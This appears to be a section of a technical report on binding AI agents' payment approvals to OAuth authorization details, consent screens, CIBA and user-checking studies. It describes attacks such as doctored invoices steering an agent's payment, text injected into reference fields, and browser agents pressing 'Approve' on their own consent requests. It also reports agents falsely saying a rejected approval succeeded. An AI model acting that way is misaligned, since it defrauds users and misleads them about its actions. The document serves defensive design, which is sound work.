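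A strict server might reject the £5,000 example on that last point because the challenge names Example Ltd but gives no account number, so the signature can't protect it. If the payment API accepted the account number as a separate part of the order, the approval wouldn't determine where the money goes. The example is only meant to show the format, but a bank that copied it should add the payee's account.

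### Waiting for the answer

The authorization server decides whose approval the payment needs, which may be a manager's instead of the user's. A manager can take several minutes to respond, so the client polls the server for the result. In the example, the server gives the client an identifier for the pending request, `txn-authz-abc123`, with a lifetime of 300 seconds and a polling interval of 5 seconds. Receiving the identifier only means that the server has accepted the challenge for processing.

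While the manager is deciding, the server responds with `authorization_pending`. If it responds with `slow_down`, the client must wait at least five seconds longer between attempts. The server returns `access_denied` if the manager refuses and `expired_token` if nobody decides in time. It must also check that whoever asks for the result is the client that submitted the challenge or has permission to collect the result.

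If the manager approves, the client receives an access token containing the `txn` identifier and the approved details, and passes the token to the agent. The agent has 120 seconds to repeat its order, and the payment API compares the order with the approved details before it pays. The sample token is a bearer token, although Rosomakho and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens for high-impact operations, and a £5,000 payment would probably count as high-impact. In an earlier working copy of the draft, the authorization server issued a new kind of credential, a transaction token. Version 00 uses an ordinary access token so that existing checks and protections still apply.

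The approved details may be narrower than the challenge but never broader. For the £5,000 payment, the rule works out like this:

| Change by the authorization server | Result |
|---|---|
| Require payment by the end of the day | allowed, if the type has a field for this |
| Reduce the amount to £4,000 | allowed, but the token doesn't cover the £5,000 order |
| Raise the amount to £6,000 | forbidden |
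| Remove the payee's name | forbidden, because the approval would no longer limit the payee |
| Add the action `cancel` | forbidden |

Narrowing is more useful for access to data. If an agent asks to read and edit a folder, the owner could let it only read. But RFC 9396 has no general method for comparing two sets of details, so the designers of each type have to define what counts as narrower.

### Who could lie, and who would notice

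The signed challenge guarantees that the customer sees the order as the payment API described it, but not that the order is what the customer wanted. If the agent orders €123.50 for the attacker's IBAN, the API will sign a challenge with that IBAN. In Zehavi's example, the API also copies the payee's name from the agent's order, so the customer would see "Merchant A" next to the attacker's account number. A bank that can look up the account holder could show the real name instead, but neither draft requires this.

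The table shows who could notice each problem under the three arrangements:

| What goes wrong | The client writes the details | The API supplies unsigned details | The API signs a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser extension changes the payment | the authorization server, if the client signs or pushes the request | the authorization server, if the client signs or pushes the request | the authorization server, because the signature fails |
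| The agent alters the description | the customer, or the API if the later order differs | the customer, or the API if the later order differs | the client and the authorization server, because the signature fails |
| The agent orders the wrong payment from the start | the customer | the customer | the approving party |
| The API misdescribes the order | does not apply | the client, if it knows the original order | the client, if it knows the original order; the signature is evidence later |

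A description from the resource server helps most when the agent's order is hard to understand on its own. Suppose an agent asks to delete folder 8841 and describes it as temporary files. The file server can look up the folder and state in the challenge that it contains the payroll records. In the invoice example, the order already contains the amount and the IBAN, so the bank adds little unless it checks the name.

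The arrangement also requires more trust in the resource server. That matters little when a bank describes a payment from an account it already controls. But an agent that books travel deals with many companies, and a hotel's server could describe a nonrefundable rate as flexible. The authorization server can reduce this risk by accepting challenges only from servers it recognizes, but someone then has to decide which servers to trust.

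### Asking for a stronger login

The transaction challenge is easy to confuse with step-up authentication, which Bertocci and Campbell (2023) define in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470). In both, the API refuses a call, and the client returns to the authorization server for a new token and tries again. But in step-up authentication, the API refuses the call because it requires a better login.

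Suppose the customer logged in with a password in the morning and the agent orders the payment in the afternoon. The payment API rejects the request with the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. According to the IETF's *OAuth Authn Challenge* (2023), a late draft of the standard, the API can use the parameter `max_age` to require a recent login, for example one from the last 300 seconds, and `acr_values` to require a stronger kind, such as one with a security key. The customer logs in again, and the client receives a token that meets these requirements.

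The bank now has better evidence that the customer is present, but none that the customer agreed to pay €123.50 to Merchant A, because the API's request covered only the login. If the new token has the scope `payments`, an agent with the doctored invoice can use the token to pay the attacker. The customer may believe that touching the security key approved the payment to Merchant A.

Rosomakho and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as complementary. Step-up authentication always concerns the user behind the original token, while a transaction may need someone else's approval. For the £5,000 payment, a company could require the manager to log in with a security key and then approve the amount and the payee.

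## How the request reaches the person who approves it

The request describes the action in JSON, which few bank customers can read, so the authorization server has to turn it into a screen or a notification before anyone can approve it. RFC 9396 doesn't define what this looks like. A payment, a medical record and an email need different wording, and whoever runs the server has to supply it for each type of request.

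### From JSON to a readable prompt

Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest giving the server a separate module, or renderer, for each authorization details type. When the agent's request to pay Merchant A arrives, such a server could process it like this:

1. The server checks the object against the definition of `payment_initiation`.
2. It uses the `type` field to choose the renderer for payments.
3. The renderer puts each field into words and formats the values for the customer's language.
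4. The server neutralizes any characters in the client's text that the screen might interpret as code.
5. The server adds what it knows from its own records, such as the client's registered name.

The result might look like this:

| In the request | On the customer's screen |
|---|---|
| `"currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50"` | Amount: €123.50 |
| `"creditorName": "Merchant A"` | Payee: Merchant A (name supplied by the assistant) |
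| `"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"` | Account: DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03 |
| `"remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2026-118"` | Reference: Invoice 2026-118 |
| `"actions": ["initiate", "status", "cancel"]` | The assistant may make this payment, check its status and cancel it |
| `"locations": ["https://example.com/payments"]` | nothing, if the bank has only one payment API |

A mistake in the renderer can mislead the customer about a request that passed the earlier checks. Suppose the bank adds the `repeat` field for standing orders to its type definition but forgets to update the renderer. A request with `"repeat": "monthly"` is now valid, but the customer still sees a single payment of €123.50. A renderer should therefore not display an object that contains a field it can't handle. A generic renderer that lists every name and value would leave nothing out, but the customer would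 have to work out what `remittanceInformationUnstructured` means.

The server has to sanitize line breaks in the client's text as well as web code. An attacker could put "Invoice 2026-118" in the reference field, followed by "Payee verified by your bank" on a new line. Unicode also has invisible characters that reverse the direction of text, which can make a line look different from what the server stored. A renderer can remove such characters and confine the client's text to one labeled line. It can't check whether an ordinary sentence is true, so the bank needs to show its own statements in a part of the screen where the client's text never appears.

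When a request contains scopes as well as `authorization_details`, the server must show the customer both. If the client sends the €123.50 payment together with the scope `payments`, a screen showing only the payment would mislead the customer, who would also be granting permission for transfers in general. How the two combine depends on the API, but RFC 9396 recommends that each API use only one of them.

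### What the customer fills in

Some details have to come from the customer. RFC 9396 lets the authorization server add them to the object during approval, which is called enrichment, as long as the type's definition allows it. In an example by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client asks for account information but leaves the choice of accounts to the customer. It sends three empty lists as placeholders, and the server fills them in:

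| List | In the request | After the customer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| `accounts` | empty | a bank account and a payment card |
| `balances` | empty | the bank account |
| `transactions` | empty | the bank account and the card |

The client can now see the card's transactions but not its balance. The request also sets `recurringIndicator` to true, presumably to ask for repeated access. The customer should see this next to the list of accounts, because approving access for a year is a different decision from approving a single look.

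An empty list can be as risky as a missing amount. If the customer selects no accounts and the API treats the empty list as "no restriction", the client gets access to every account.

For the €123.50 payment, the customer chooses the account to debit. RFC 9396's sample token lists this account in a separate field, `debtorAccount`, and records that the customer owns it. The payment object stays as the client wrote it. In another example, a client asks to read a medical record without knowing its number. The user picks the record, and the server adds its number and the address where the client can find the record.

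The server should make these additions before it asks for the final confirmation. Otherwise the token will contain details that the customer did not approve.

### Dynamic linking in EU law

European payment law already requires banks to tie approvals to specific payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical rules for strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, generate an authentication code specific to both, and accept the code only for that amount and payee.

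For the invoice, the bank's app could show "€123.50 to Merchant A", ask for a fingerprint, and then sign the amount and the IBAN with a key stored on the phone. The signature is the authentication code, so if an attacker changes the IBAN afterwards, the code no longer matches and the bank must reject it. The regulation doesn't prescribe this technique, and its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) also mention one-time passwords and other cryptographic methods.

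The `authorization_details` parameter in RFC 9396 can carry the amount and the payee from the agent to the bank's screen. Under dynamic linking, the authentication code is evidence of what the customer agreed to on that screen. A token for exactly €123.50 wouldn't satisfy the regulation if the customer had never seen the amount.

The code also has to identify the payee precisely enough. The European Banking Authority's Q&A entry *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* concerns whether a code may cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. A code that covered only the last four digits of Merchant A's IBAN, 8603, would also fit roughly one in 10,000 other accounts. Using the whole IBAN avoids this problem.

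In the recitals, the payer specifies the amount and the payee when initiating the transaction. With an agent, the customer may only have said "pay the invoice" and may first see the IBAN on the bank's screen. The law ensures that they can see the payee, but they may not recognize the account number.

The EU's consolidated text of the regulation is dated 12 September 2023. The EU has also been working on a new payment services regulation to replace the directive behind these rules, so a bank should check which text applies. The UK's version, the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, also requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the code be specific to that amount and payee.

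### Asking a customer who is away

A customer can't approve a request on a browser consent screen if they aren't at the browser. For example, they might tell the agent in the morning to pay Merchant A's invoice when it comes in, then be on a train when it arrives. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol, lets the client ask for approval on a separate device, usually the customer's phone, and the request can include `authorization_details`.

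Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* describes how this works on the authorization servers that Auth0 provides to other companies. For the invoice, the process would be:

1. The client sends the authorization server its own credentials, the customer's user ID, a short message and the `authorization_details`. As with a pushed request, none of this passes through the customer's browser.
2. The server returns an identifier for the request, `auth_req_id`, which is valid for 300 seconds by default.
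3. The client polls for the result about every five seconds, as it would with a transaction challenge.
4. The server sends a notification to the customer's phone.
5. The app on the phone fetches the details of the request from the authorization server. It doesn't rely on the agent for them.
6. The app shows the payment, and the customer accepts or declines.
7. The app sends the decision to the authorization server.
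8. The client asks again and receives a final answer.
9. If the customer accepted, the answer contains an access token and the approved `authorization_details`. If not, it contains the error `access_denied`.

Auth0 treats every CIBA request as new, even if the customer has approved an identical one before. If the agent asks to pay the invoice again, the customer gets a second notification.

The customer might not look at their phone within 300 seconds. The client can request a longer period of up to 72 hours, but above 300 seconds Auth0's server sends an email instead of a push notification. Auth0 says the `access_denied` error means that the customer either declined or let the request expire. The agent can't tell which from the error, so if a developer makes it retry automatically, it may pester a customer who has already said no.

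### What authorization_details adds to the message

The short message in step 1 is called `binding_message`. It connects the prompt on the phone with the task on the other device, for example by showing the same code on both. Auth0 requires one in every CIBA request and limits it to 64 characters. In the sample request it is "Confirm payment of 2500", which leaves out the currency and the payee.

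The payment to Merchant A happens to fit, since "Pay EUR 123.50 to Merchant A DE02100100109307118603" has 51 characters. But Auth0 allows only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks in the message. The @ sign isn't allowed, so the message for an agent's request to send an email couldn't include the recipient's address.

Even a complete message doesn't limit what the agent can do. If the client sends the 51 characters with the scope `payments` and no `authorization_details`, the customer reads about one payment and the agent receives a token for payments in general. The two parameters in Auth0's sample compare like this:

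| | `binding_message` | `authorization_details` |
|---|---|---|
| Required | yes | no |
| Content | "Confirm payment of 2500" | 2,500 US dollars for Hanna Herwitz, with both account numbers (partly hidden) and a subject line |
| Returned with the token | no | yes |
| Can limit the payment | no | yes, if the payment API checks it |

Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, a guide for developers of agents, contrasts a generic prompt with "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp". The second is better, but a client could produce the same sentence with the message alone. The `authorization_details` make it possible to limit the agent to that payment after the person approves it.

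The client writes both parameters, so they can contradict each other. A client could send "Confirm payment of 123.50" with details for €1,235.00. A server can't reliably compare free text with a JSON object, so the app should show the details most prominently.

Auth0's sample needs some changes before a bank could use it. The destination account appears as a row of x's followed by 9876, which has the same weakness as an authentication code based on four digits. The object should contain the full number, even if the app shortens it for display. The sample data for the phone include the scopes `read:profile` and `write:profile`, so a customer who approves the transfer would also let the client edit their profile.

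### Approvals in the middle of a task

CIBA works well when the client's developer knows in advance which steps need approval. In Auth0's example, an agent finds a flight and a hotel for a business trip and asks the user before buying them. The developer can write code that sends a CIBA request just before the purchase.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues point out in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (individual IETF draft, version 02, June 2026) that only the client can start a request in CIBA, which doesn't suit cases where the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task. They don't give an example, but this could happen if the trip-planning agent passes the hotel booking to a second agent at another company, which orders the payment. If the payment API then requires approval, the second agent may be unable to request it because it may not be a client of the customer's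 authorization server. CIBA has no message for sending the requirement back to the client that could request approval. The signed transaction challenge is one proposed solution.

An agent that pauses for approval also has to save its place in the task and continue when the answer comes, perhaps the next day. By then the room may cost €20 more, and the approval would no longer match the booking.

In July, the IETF (2026) published version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which has the same note about CIBA. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads (WIMSE) had adopted the draft and replaced it with a working group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

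### Confirmation inside the agent's own interface

Many agents ask for confirmation in their own window, with a question such as "Pay €123.50 to Merchant A?" and a button. According to Kasselman and colleagues, this confirmation does not by itself count as authorization, and the agent must bind it to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. Their draft recommends that the agent turn the click into an OAuth request, for instance through CIBA, before it uses a protected API.

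If the customer approves a payment in the agent's window, the bank can't see the click and has to rely on the agent's report of it. A compromised agent could report a click that never happened, or show the customer one payment and order another. If the customer approves through the authorization server, the server displays the payment itself and can identify the account that approved it.

This protection makes approval somewhat less convenient. In the worst case, the customer confirms the payment in the chat, then picks up their phone, reads the same details again and approves them a second time. The client may take another five seconds to detect the approval. This is a small burden for one invoice, but an agent that sends 30 routine emails a day would interrupt its user 30 times, and people may stop reading prompts that appear so often.

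Developers can avoid some of the duplicate prompts. If the authorization server is going to ask the user, the agent doesn't have to ask first. The rule also doesn't require a new server prompt for each action that an existing grant covers. For example, a user could approve once that the agent may move messages between folders, and the agent could still ask in its own window before each move. If the agent ignored the user's answer, it could move messages, but the grant wouldn't let it delete them. For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, the second prompt seems worthwhile.

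### Keeping the agent away from the approval button

Moving the approval request to the authorization server doesn't help if the agent can approve it. Some agents operate a browser in which the user is already signed in. If the consent screen opens there, the agent can press "Approve", and the server receives a click from a valid session. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested browser agents in such sessions. Without a defense, the agents completed an unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs.

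An agent that can operate the consent screen can approve its own request, even if the request is signed and the screen is clear. The approval therefore has to depend on something the agent can't operate. A push notification works if the agent has no access to the phone. If a manager approves the request from a separate account, the agent usually can't access that account.

Email is riskier because an agent might be able to approve its own request. Auth0's email contains a link to a consent page, where the customer has to log in. An agent that can read the customer's inbox and use the passwords saved in their browser might be able to open the link and log in. Auth0's server uses email whenever the client asks for an approval window longer than 300 seconds, so the risk is greatest for requests that give an absent customer time to respond.

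A bank can reduce the risk by requiring a fingerprint or a touch on a security key for each approval. Kasselman and colleagues recommend phishing-resistant authentication, such as a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces a password), when a user delegates access to an agent. But if the customer uses the passkey only to log in, the agent can still press the button later in that session.

### Checking an approval against the task

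Hossen also tested a defense for services where the agent can reach the button. The service compares each approval with what the user's task named:

1. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the task authorizes. For an access grant, an entry names the client and the account. For a webhook, which sends a service's event data to an outside address, it names that address.
2. The agent works in the user's session as usual. Nothing it reads can change the list.
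3. When the agent submits an approval, the service looks up the pending request in its own records and compares it with the list.
4. If the request matches an entry, the service carries it out. Otherwise it refuses.

With this check, the agents still submitted the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one. Some agents tried again, so the service rejected 103 requests in total. Legitimate requests went through in all 73 runs whose task had named the action. When Hossen instead put the policy in Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt as an instruction, 7 of 10 attacks succeeded.

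The comparison has to be precise. In one control, the task named the account "Billing Workspace Archive", while the pending request was for "Billing Workspace". Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval in all five runs, and the service rejected it because the account was wrong. A list that named only the client would have let these approvals through. GPT-5.5 detected the difference and submitted no approval in eight runs.

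The 70 rejections are not very surprising, because the tasks in those runs authorized nothing, so the list was empty and the service had to refuse whatever it received. Producing a correct list from an ordinary request is harder. Hossen either supplied the list directly or used a program that recognized two fixed forms of task. If a user writes "complete any pending setup tasks", the list stays empty, and the service refuses even a legitimate webhook until the user restates the task with the address.

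Paying the invoice would raise the same problem, because "pay Merchant A's invoice" contains no IBAN. The customer would have to type it in or choose Merchant A from a list of saved payees. Choosing from the list would protect against a doctored invoice, as a signing service's supplier list would. The bank could store the entry as an `authorization_details` object with the amount and the IBAN.

A real service would also have to recognize that an agent is using the session and receive the list through a channel that content the agent reads can't influence. Hossen's test server didn't have to solve either problem, and it didn't require a login at approval. The check didn't compare the scope with the task. Hossen notes that a real list would have to name the scope, because an OAuth client chooses the scope.

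When the service refuses a request, it should tell the user directly. In 53 of the 70 runs, the request was for access to an account. In two of those runs, the agent wrote in its final report that the approval had gone through, although the service had rejected it. In another 49, the agent told the user to approve the access as a next step. A user who followed that advice would grant the same access that the service had just refused.

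## Whether people check what they approve

A prompt that shows an amount and an IBAN gives the customer something to check, unlike "Allow this assistant to make payments?" But it stops a payment to an attacker's account only if it shows the IBAN, the customer reads it, and the customer realizes it is wrong. The chance of stopping the payment is the product of the chances of these three steps. For example, if every prompt showed the IBAN, half of all customers compared it with another copy, and 80% of those noticed a difference, the prompts would stop 40% of redirected payments.

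Structured details determine what appears on the screen. Experiments can test whether people read it and recognize a mistake, and most of the useful ones come from online banking.

### Altered account numbers in online banking

Older experiments tested the same task. Banks sent customers a text message with the details of a transfer and a one-time code. If malware on the computer had changed the payee, the message showed the wrong account, and the customer was supposed to notice before typing in the code. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) summarized the results. When half the digits of the account number were different, 21% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 61% when only one digit in eight was different.

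The 21% is probably the better guide to fraud today. An IBAN's two check digits expose any change to a single digit, so a bank would reject an IBAN altered that way before the customer saw it. The attacker's real account number would usually differ from Merchant A's in many places. But a German IBAN has 22 characters, so comparing it is more tedious than comparing eight digits.

Kiljan (2017), in *Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking*, ran a pilot with an imitation bank. Ten students made transfers over six days, with instructions to compare the details in their browser carefully with those in an email. The software changed one digit of the IBAN in 33 of their 68 attempts, and they approved 10 of these (30%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, even if the attempts were independent.

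Six of the ten students in the pilot fell for at least one attack, and five of those six had started with a normal transfer. The other four caught every attack, and three of them faced one on their first attempt. Kiljan suggests that people are most careful the first time they use a method. The sample is too small to establish that, but a much larger study of coding agents, described below, found a similar decline.

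Haupert and Gabert studied conditions closer to everyday banking in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (2019). They asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices using their own bank's confirmation method. In the second transfer, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and showed the false number on the web page that asked for the one-time code. The customer's separate device also showed the false number, because it correctly displayed what the bank had received. Most participants did not verify their transactions at all. Many others compared the device with the web page instead of the invoice and saw matching numbers. Participants with a technical background were less likely to fall for the attack.

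Most of the banks sampled in Haupert's dissertation, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (2019), had encouraged this mistake by repeating the transfer details on the page where customers entered the code. A customer could easily use that page as the reference, although malware on the computer could alter it. Yet the banks' terms required customers to compare the details with the payment they had intended.

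An agent's chat window can mislead people in the same way. If the agent writes "I'm paying Merchant A at this IBAN" and the same IBAN appears on the customer's phone, the match shows only that the agent sent the same number to both places. The customer needs a copy of the IBAN that did not come from the agent.

### When the reference is wrong too

Checking a payment against the invoice does not reveal the doctored invoice attack. Haupert describes a version without an agent, in which an attacker takes over the customer's mailbox and changes the IBAN in an invoice before the customer reads it. A careful customer compares the details the bank shows with the invoice, finds no difference and pays the attacker. The customer may not discover the fraud until the real merchant sends a reminder.

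He also explains why an attacker would leave the amount unchanged. Customers usually know quite precisely how much they owe and can check "€123.50" from memory, but they need a trustworthy copy of the payee's IBAN to check "DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03".

Some people refuse a fraudulent request without understanding what is wrong with it. Fachgebiet Mensch-Maschine-Systeme (2017), a German research group for human-machine systems, presented a study in which participants received a fake request to send back a transfer. Although 44% did not recognize the attack, only 12% sent the money. One reason for not sending it was that the payees did not match. A vague doubt can evidently be enough to make someone refuse, so a prompt should make declining as easy as approving.

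### Approval rates for coding agents

Most of the recent figures on agents' permission prompts come from programming, where agents ask to run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it reported a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

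A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a developer who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97%. Testing whether people read the prompts requires including a harmful command and seeing whether they approve it.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

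A bank's customers might do better. The testers were not risking their own projects or money, and a shell command is harder to read than a payee and an amount. A customer with one invoice to pay also won't have clicked through 50 prompts beforehand. But even the testers who had seen few prompts missed an obvious command about five times out of six, and an IBAN from a doctored invoice is harder to spot because it looks like any other IBAN.

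Anthropic also had a product to promote, since the article announced that an automated classifier would replace most of the prompts by default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so 110 would still have passed if both had reviewed every command. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's earlier article reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

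People who tire of prompts may also switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled. Some users had written a rule that allowed any Python program, which lets the agent run almost anything. A system that asks for precise approval too often can end up with permissions as broad as the `payments` scope.

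The type of question also seems to matter. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. This shows that the same people don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't measure how often they caught mistakes, since they may have wanted a different plan.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) predicts that the problem will spread beyond programming as agents multiply, with users facing thousands of authorization requests and approving them reflexively. The forecast is not based on measurements, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

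### The Bybit theft

In the banking experiments, the text message or the separate device showed the payment as the bank had received it. Approvers who rely on a compromised display are in a worse position. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion in assets, including 401,347 ether. The exchange kept funds in a cold wallet, which is disconnected from the internet, and collected approvals for transfers through an interface called Safe Wallet. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), each transaction needed at least three signers. The attackers altered what the signers saw, and the signers approved a transaction they did not intend.

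The signers believed they were making a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes a forensic report by the security firm Sygnia, which says the attackers gained control of the cold wallet and moved its contents to a wallet of their own. They had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to plant code aimed specifically at Bybit's signers. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that Sygnia had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems at that point. Safe confirmed the findings. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* also attributes the false display to a compromise of Safe's infrastructure.

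The signers had a hardware wallet, a separate device that stores the signing keys. Fierman, an analyst quoted in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, said they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on that device. This is one analyst's account, but it resembles what Haupert and Gabert observed. A second display protects people only if they read it and it presents the transaction in terms they can understand.

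The three approvals also provided less protection than three independent checks would have, because all the signers relied on the same interface. A company that requires two managers to approve a £5,000 payment has the same weakness if both use one consent page and an attacker controls it. The page could show Example Ltd as the payee while the authorization server records another, and the managers' logins and security keys would still work normally.

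To guard against this, the approving party's phone could generate the text it displays from the same data that it signs. With the proposed transaction challenge, an app could also verify the payment API's signature before displaying the payment. These measures would prevent an attacker who had altered only the consent page from hiding the real payee, but would not stop one who controlled the app. Large payments would therefore be safer if the two managers used different devices and software.

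### Which facts to show

People are poor at comparing long strings, which software can do almost perfectly. In 2010, Alzomai and colleagues proposed that customers photograph the transfer on their computer screen and let the phone compare it with the bank's text message. The phone converted the picture into correct text in 49 of 60 trials. An agent's request is already structured data, so a bank can compare the IBAN in `authorization_details` with the accounts the customer has paid before, without a photograph, and ask the customer only about any differences.

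For the invoice, the most useful facts would be these:

| Fact | Source | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | the request | the agent read "123,50" as 12,350 |
| One payment or a series | the request | the agent asked for a standing order |
| Name of the account holder | the bank's lookup | the account belongs to someone other than Merchant A |
| Earlier payments to this account | the bank's records | the invoice contains a new account number |
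| Full IBAN | the request | the number differs from a trusted copy |

The name and the payment history matter most for catching a doctored invoice, because neither the agent nor the attacker supplies them. The full IBAN should stay available for anyone who wants to compare it, but it can be in smaller type. API URLs and hashes can go on a separate page for experts.

Convenience features can let people approve a payment without seeing all its details. Haupert found that when an iPhone offered to fill in a code from a bank's text message, the suggestion included the amount but not the payee, so the customer could confirm the transfer without opening the message. An "Approve" button in a push notification would have the same flaw if the notification had room only for "Pay €123.50?". The button should appear only on the screen that shows the payee.

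### How to mark a new payee

A label such as "New payee" is easy to ignore, particularly if the agent shops at many different stores and the label appears almost every time. The bank can be more specific if it searches its records for the account number and, separately, for the name:

| What the bank finds | Possible text |
|---|---|
| The customer has paid this account before | "€123.50 to Merchant A. You last paid this account on 3 September." |
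| The name is familiar, but the account is not | "You have paid Merchant A five times, always to an account ending in 8603. This request is for a different account." |
| Neither is familiar | "You have never paid this account. It belongs to J. Smith." |

The middle text describes the doctored invoice. It should be rare in ordinary use, since merchants seldom change banks, so customers are less likely to get used to it. They can also check whether Merchant A really has a new account. They should call the merchant to ask, using a phone number from an older invoice, because the attacker may have changed the number on the new one. If the attacker uses a slightly different name, such as "Merchant A Services", the bank may not recognize it, but the customer will still learn that they have never paid this account.

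For an unfamiliar account, the bank could also require the customer to enter payment details. Haupert suggests making saved payees safer by hiding part of the IBAN and having the customer type it in. Kiljan proposes a stricter version, in which the customer enters the payment details on a secure device and has nothing to compare afterwards. Either method would expose an agent that had replaced the account number from a genuine invoice, but wouldn't help with a doctored invoice, because the customer would copy the attacker's number.

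### When to ask

Each unnecessary prompt uses up attention the customer may need for the next one. Asking the customer is worthwhile when they know something the bank doesn't, such as whether they ordered the goods or whether a supplier has changed banks. The bank can compare account numbers itself and can refuse a request that breaks a fixed rule without showing it to anyone.

That leaves the payments which are within the rules but unusual, and those for which the law requires an approval anyway. (Approving several actions at once can reduce the number further, but raises problems of its own, which come up with tasks of many steps.)

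### An experiment with agents' payment requests

None of these experiments compared a scope prompt with one based on `authorization_details`. To do so, researchers could ask participants to have an agent pay 20 invoices at an imitation bank, and redirect one of the payments. They would assign the participants at random to four groups:

| Group | What the participant sees | What the token allows |
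|---|---|---|
| A | one general question at the start | any payment |
| B | the amount and payee of each payment | any payment |
| C | the same as B | only the payment shown |
| D | the same as C, plus the bank's payment history | only the payment shown |

The redirection could happen at three points. If the agent changes the account after the approval, participants in groups A and B cannot notice, while the bank can refuse the payment in C and D. If the agent changes the account before asking, comparing A and C would show how much the detailed prompt helps. If the invoice itself is doctored, C and D would show whether the payment history helps participants notice the wrong account. The researchers should count the redirected payments that go through and the legitimate payments that participants refuse, and measure how long participants spend on the prompts.

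Group A sees one prompt and the other groups see 20, which is realistic but means that fatigue affects only some of the groups. The researchers could measure the effect of fatigue by placing the redirected payment second for half the participants in the 20-prompt groups and nineteenth for the rest. To reliably detect an increase from 30% to 40% in the share of redirected payments stopped, the study would need about 360 people per group for each kind of attack.

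## How the approval is carried in a token and enforced

When the customer presses "Approve", the authorization server records the approved payment and issues an access token. No money moves until the agent sends the order to the payment API. The approval limits that order only if the API receives the approved details and compares them with the order.

### What the client gets back

When it issues the access token, the authorization server must also return the `authorization_details` that the customer approved. The sample response by Lodderstedt and colleagues for the €123.50 payment contains the token, its lifetime of 3,600 seconds, a refresh token and the payment object.

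The client should read this copy, because the customer may have approved less than the client requested. If the customer chose one account out of three, the agent can see that it shouldn't ask for the balances of the other two. But a missing field doesn't necessarily mean that the customer withheld approval, because the server may leave values out of the client's copy, such as the number of the account to debit, which the agent doesn't need.

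The copy of the details in the token response doesn't authorize anything, since an agent could edit it before passing it on. The payment API must get the details from the authorization server in a form the agent can't alter. In their transaction challenge proposal (version 00, June 2026), Rosomakho and colleagues therefore forbid the API from relying on the copy.

### Signed token or introspection

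RFC 9396 requires the authorization server to make the details available to the resource server, either inside the token or on request. If the token is a signed JWT, the RFC recommends including them as a claim. A token for the invoice could contain the following, adapted from the RFC's example:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://as.example.com",
  "sub": "24400320",
  "aud": "https://example.com/payments",
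  "exp": 1791374520,
  "acr": "psd2_sca",
  "txn": "8b4729cc-32e4-4370-8cf0-5796154d1296",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "payment_initiation",
      "locations": ["https://example.com/payments"],
      "actions": ["initiate", "status", "cancel"],
      "creditorName": "Merchant A",
      "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
      "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50" },
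      "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2026-118"
    }
  ],
  "debtorAccount": { "iban": "DE40100100103307118608", "user_role": "owner" }
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the customer, `acr` indicates that they passed the strong authentication EU law requires, and `txn` is the transaction identifier. The payment API checks the signature with the authorization server's public key, so the token becomes invalid if an agent changes the amount to 1235.00. The authorization server should also filter the details for each API. If the customer approved both a payment and access to account information, the token for the payment API needs only the payment details.

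*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the alternative, introspection, in which a resource server asks the authorization server about a token. The token can then be opaque (a random string with no readable content). The payment API sends it to the authorization server, which reports whether the token is still active and returns the approved details.

| | Details in a signed JWT | Introspection |
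|---|---|---|
| Size | every call carries the details | an opaque token stays short |
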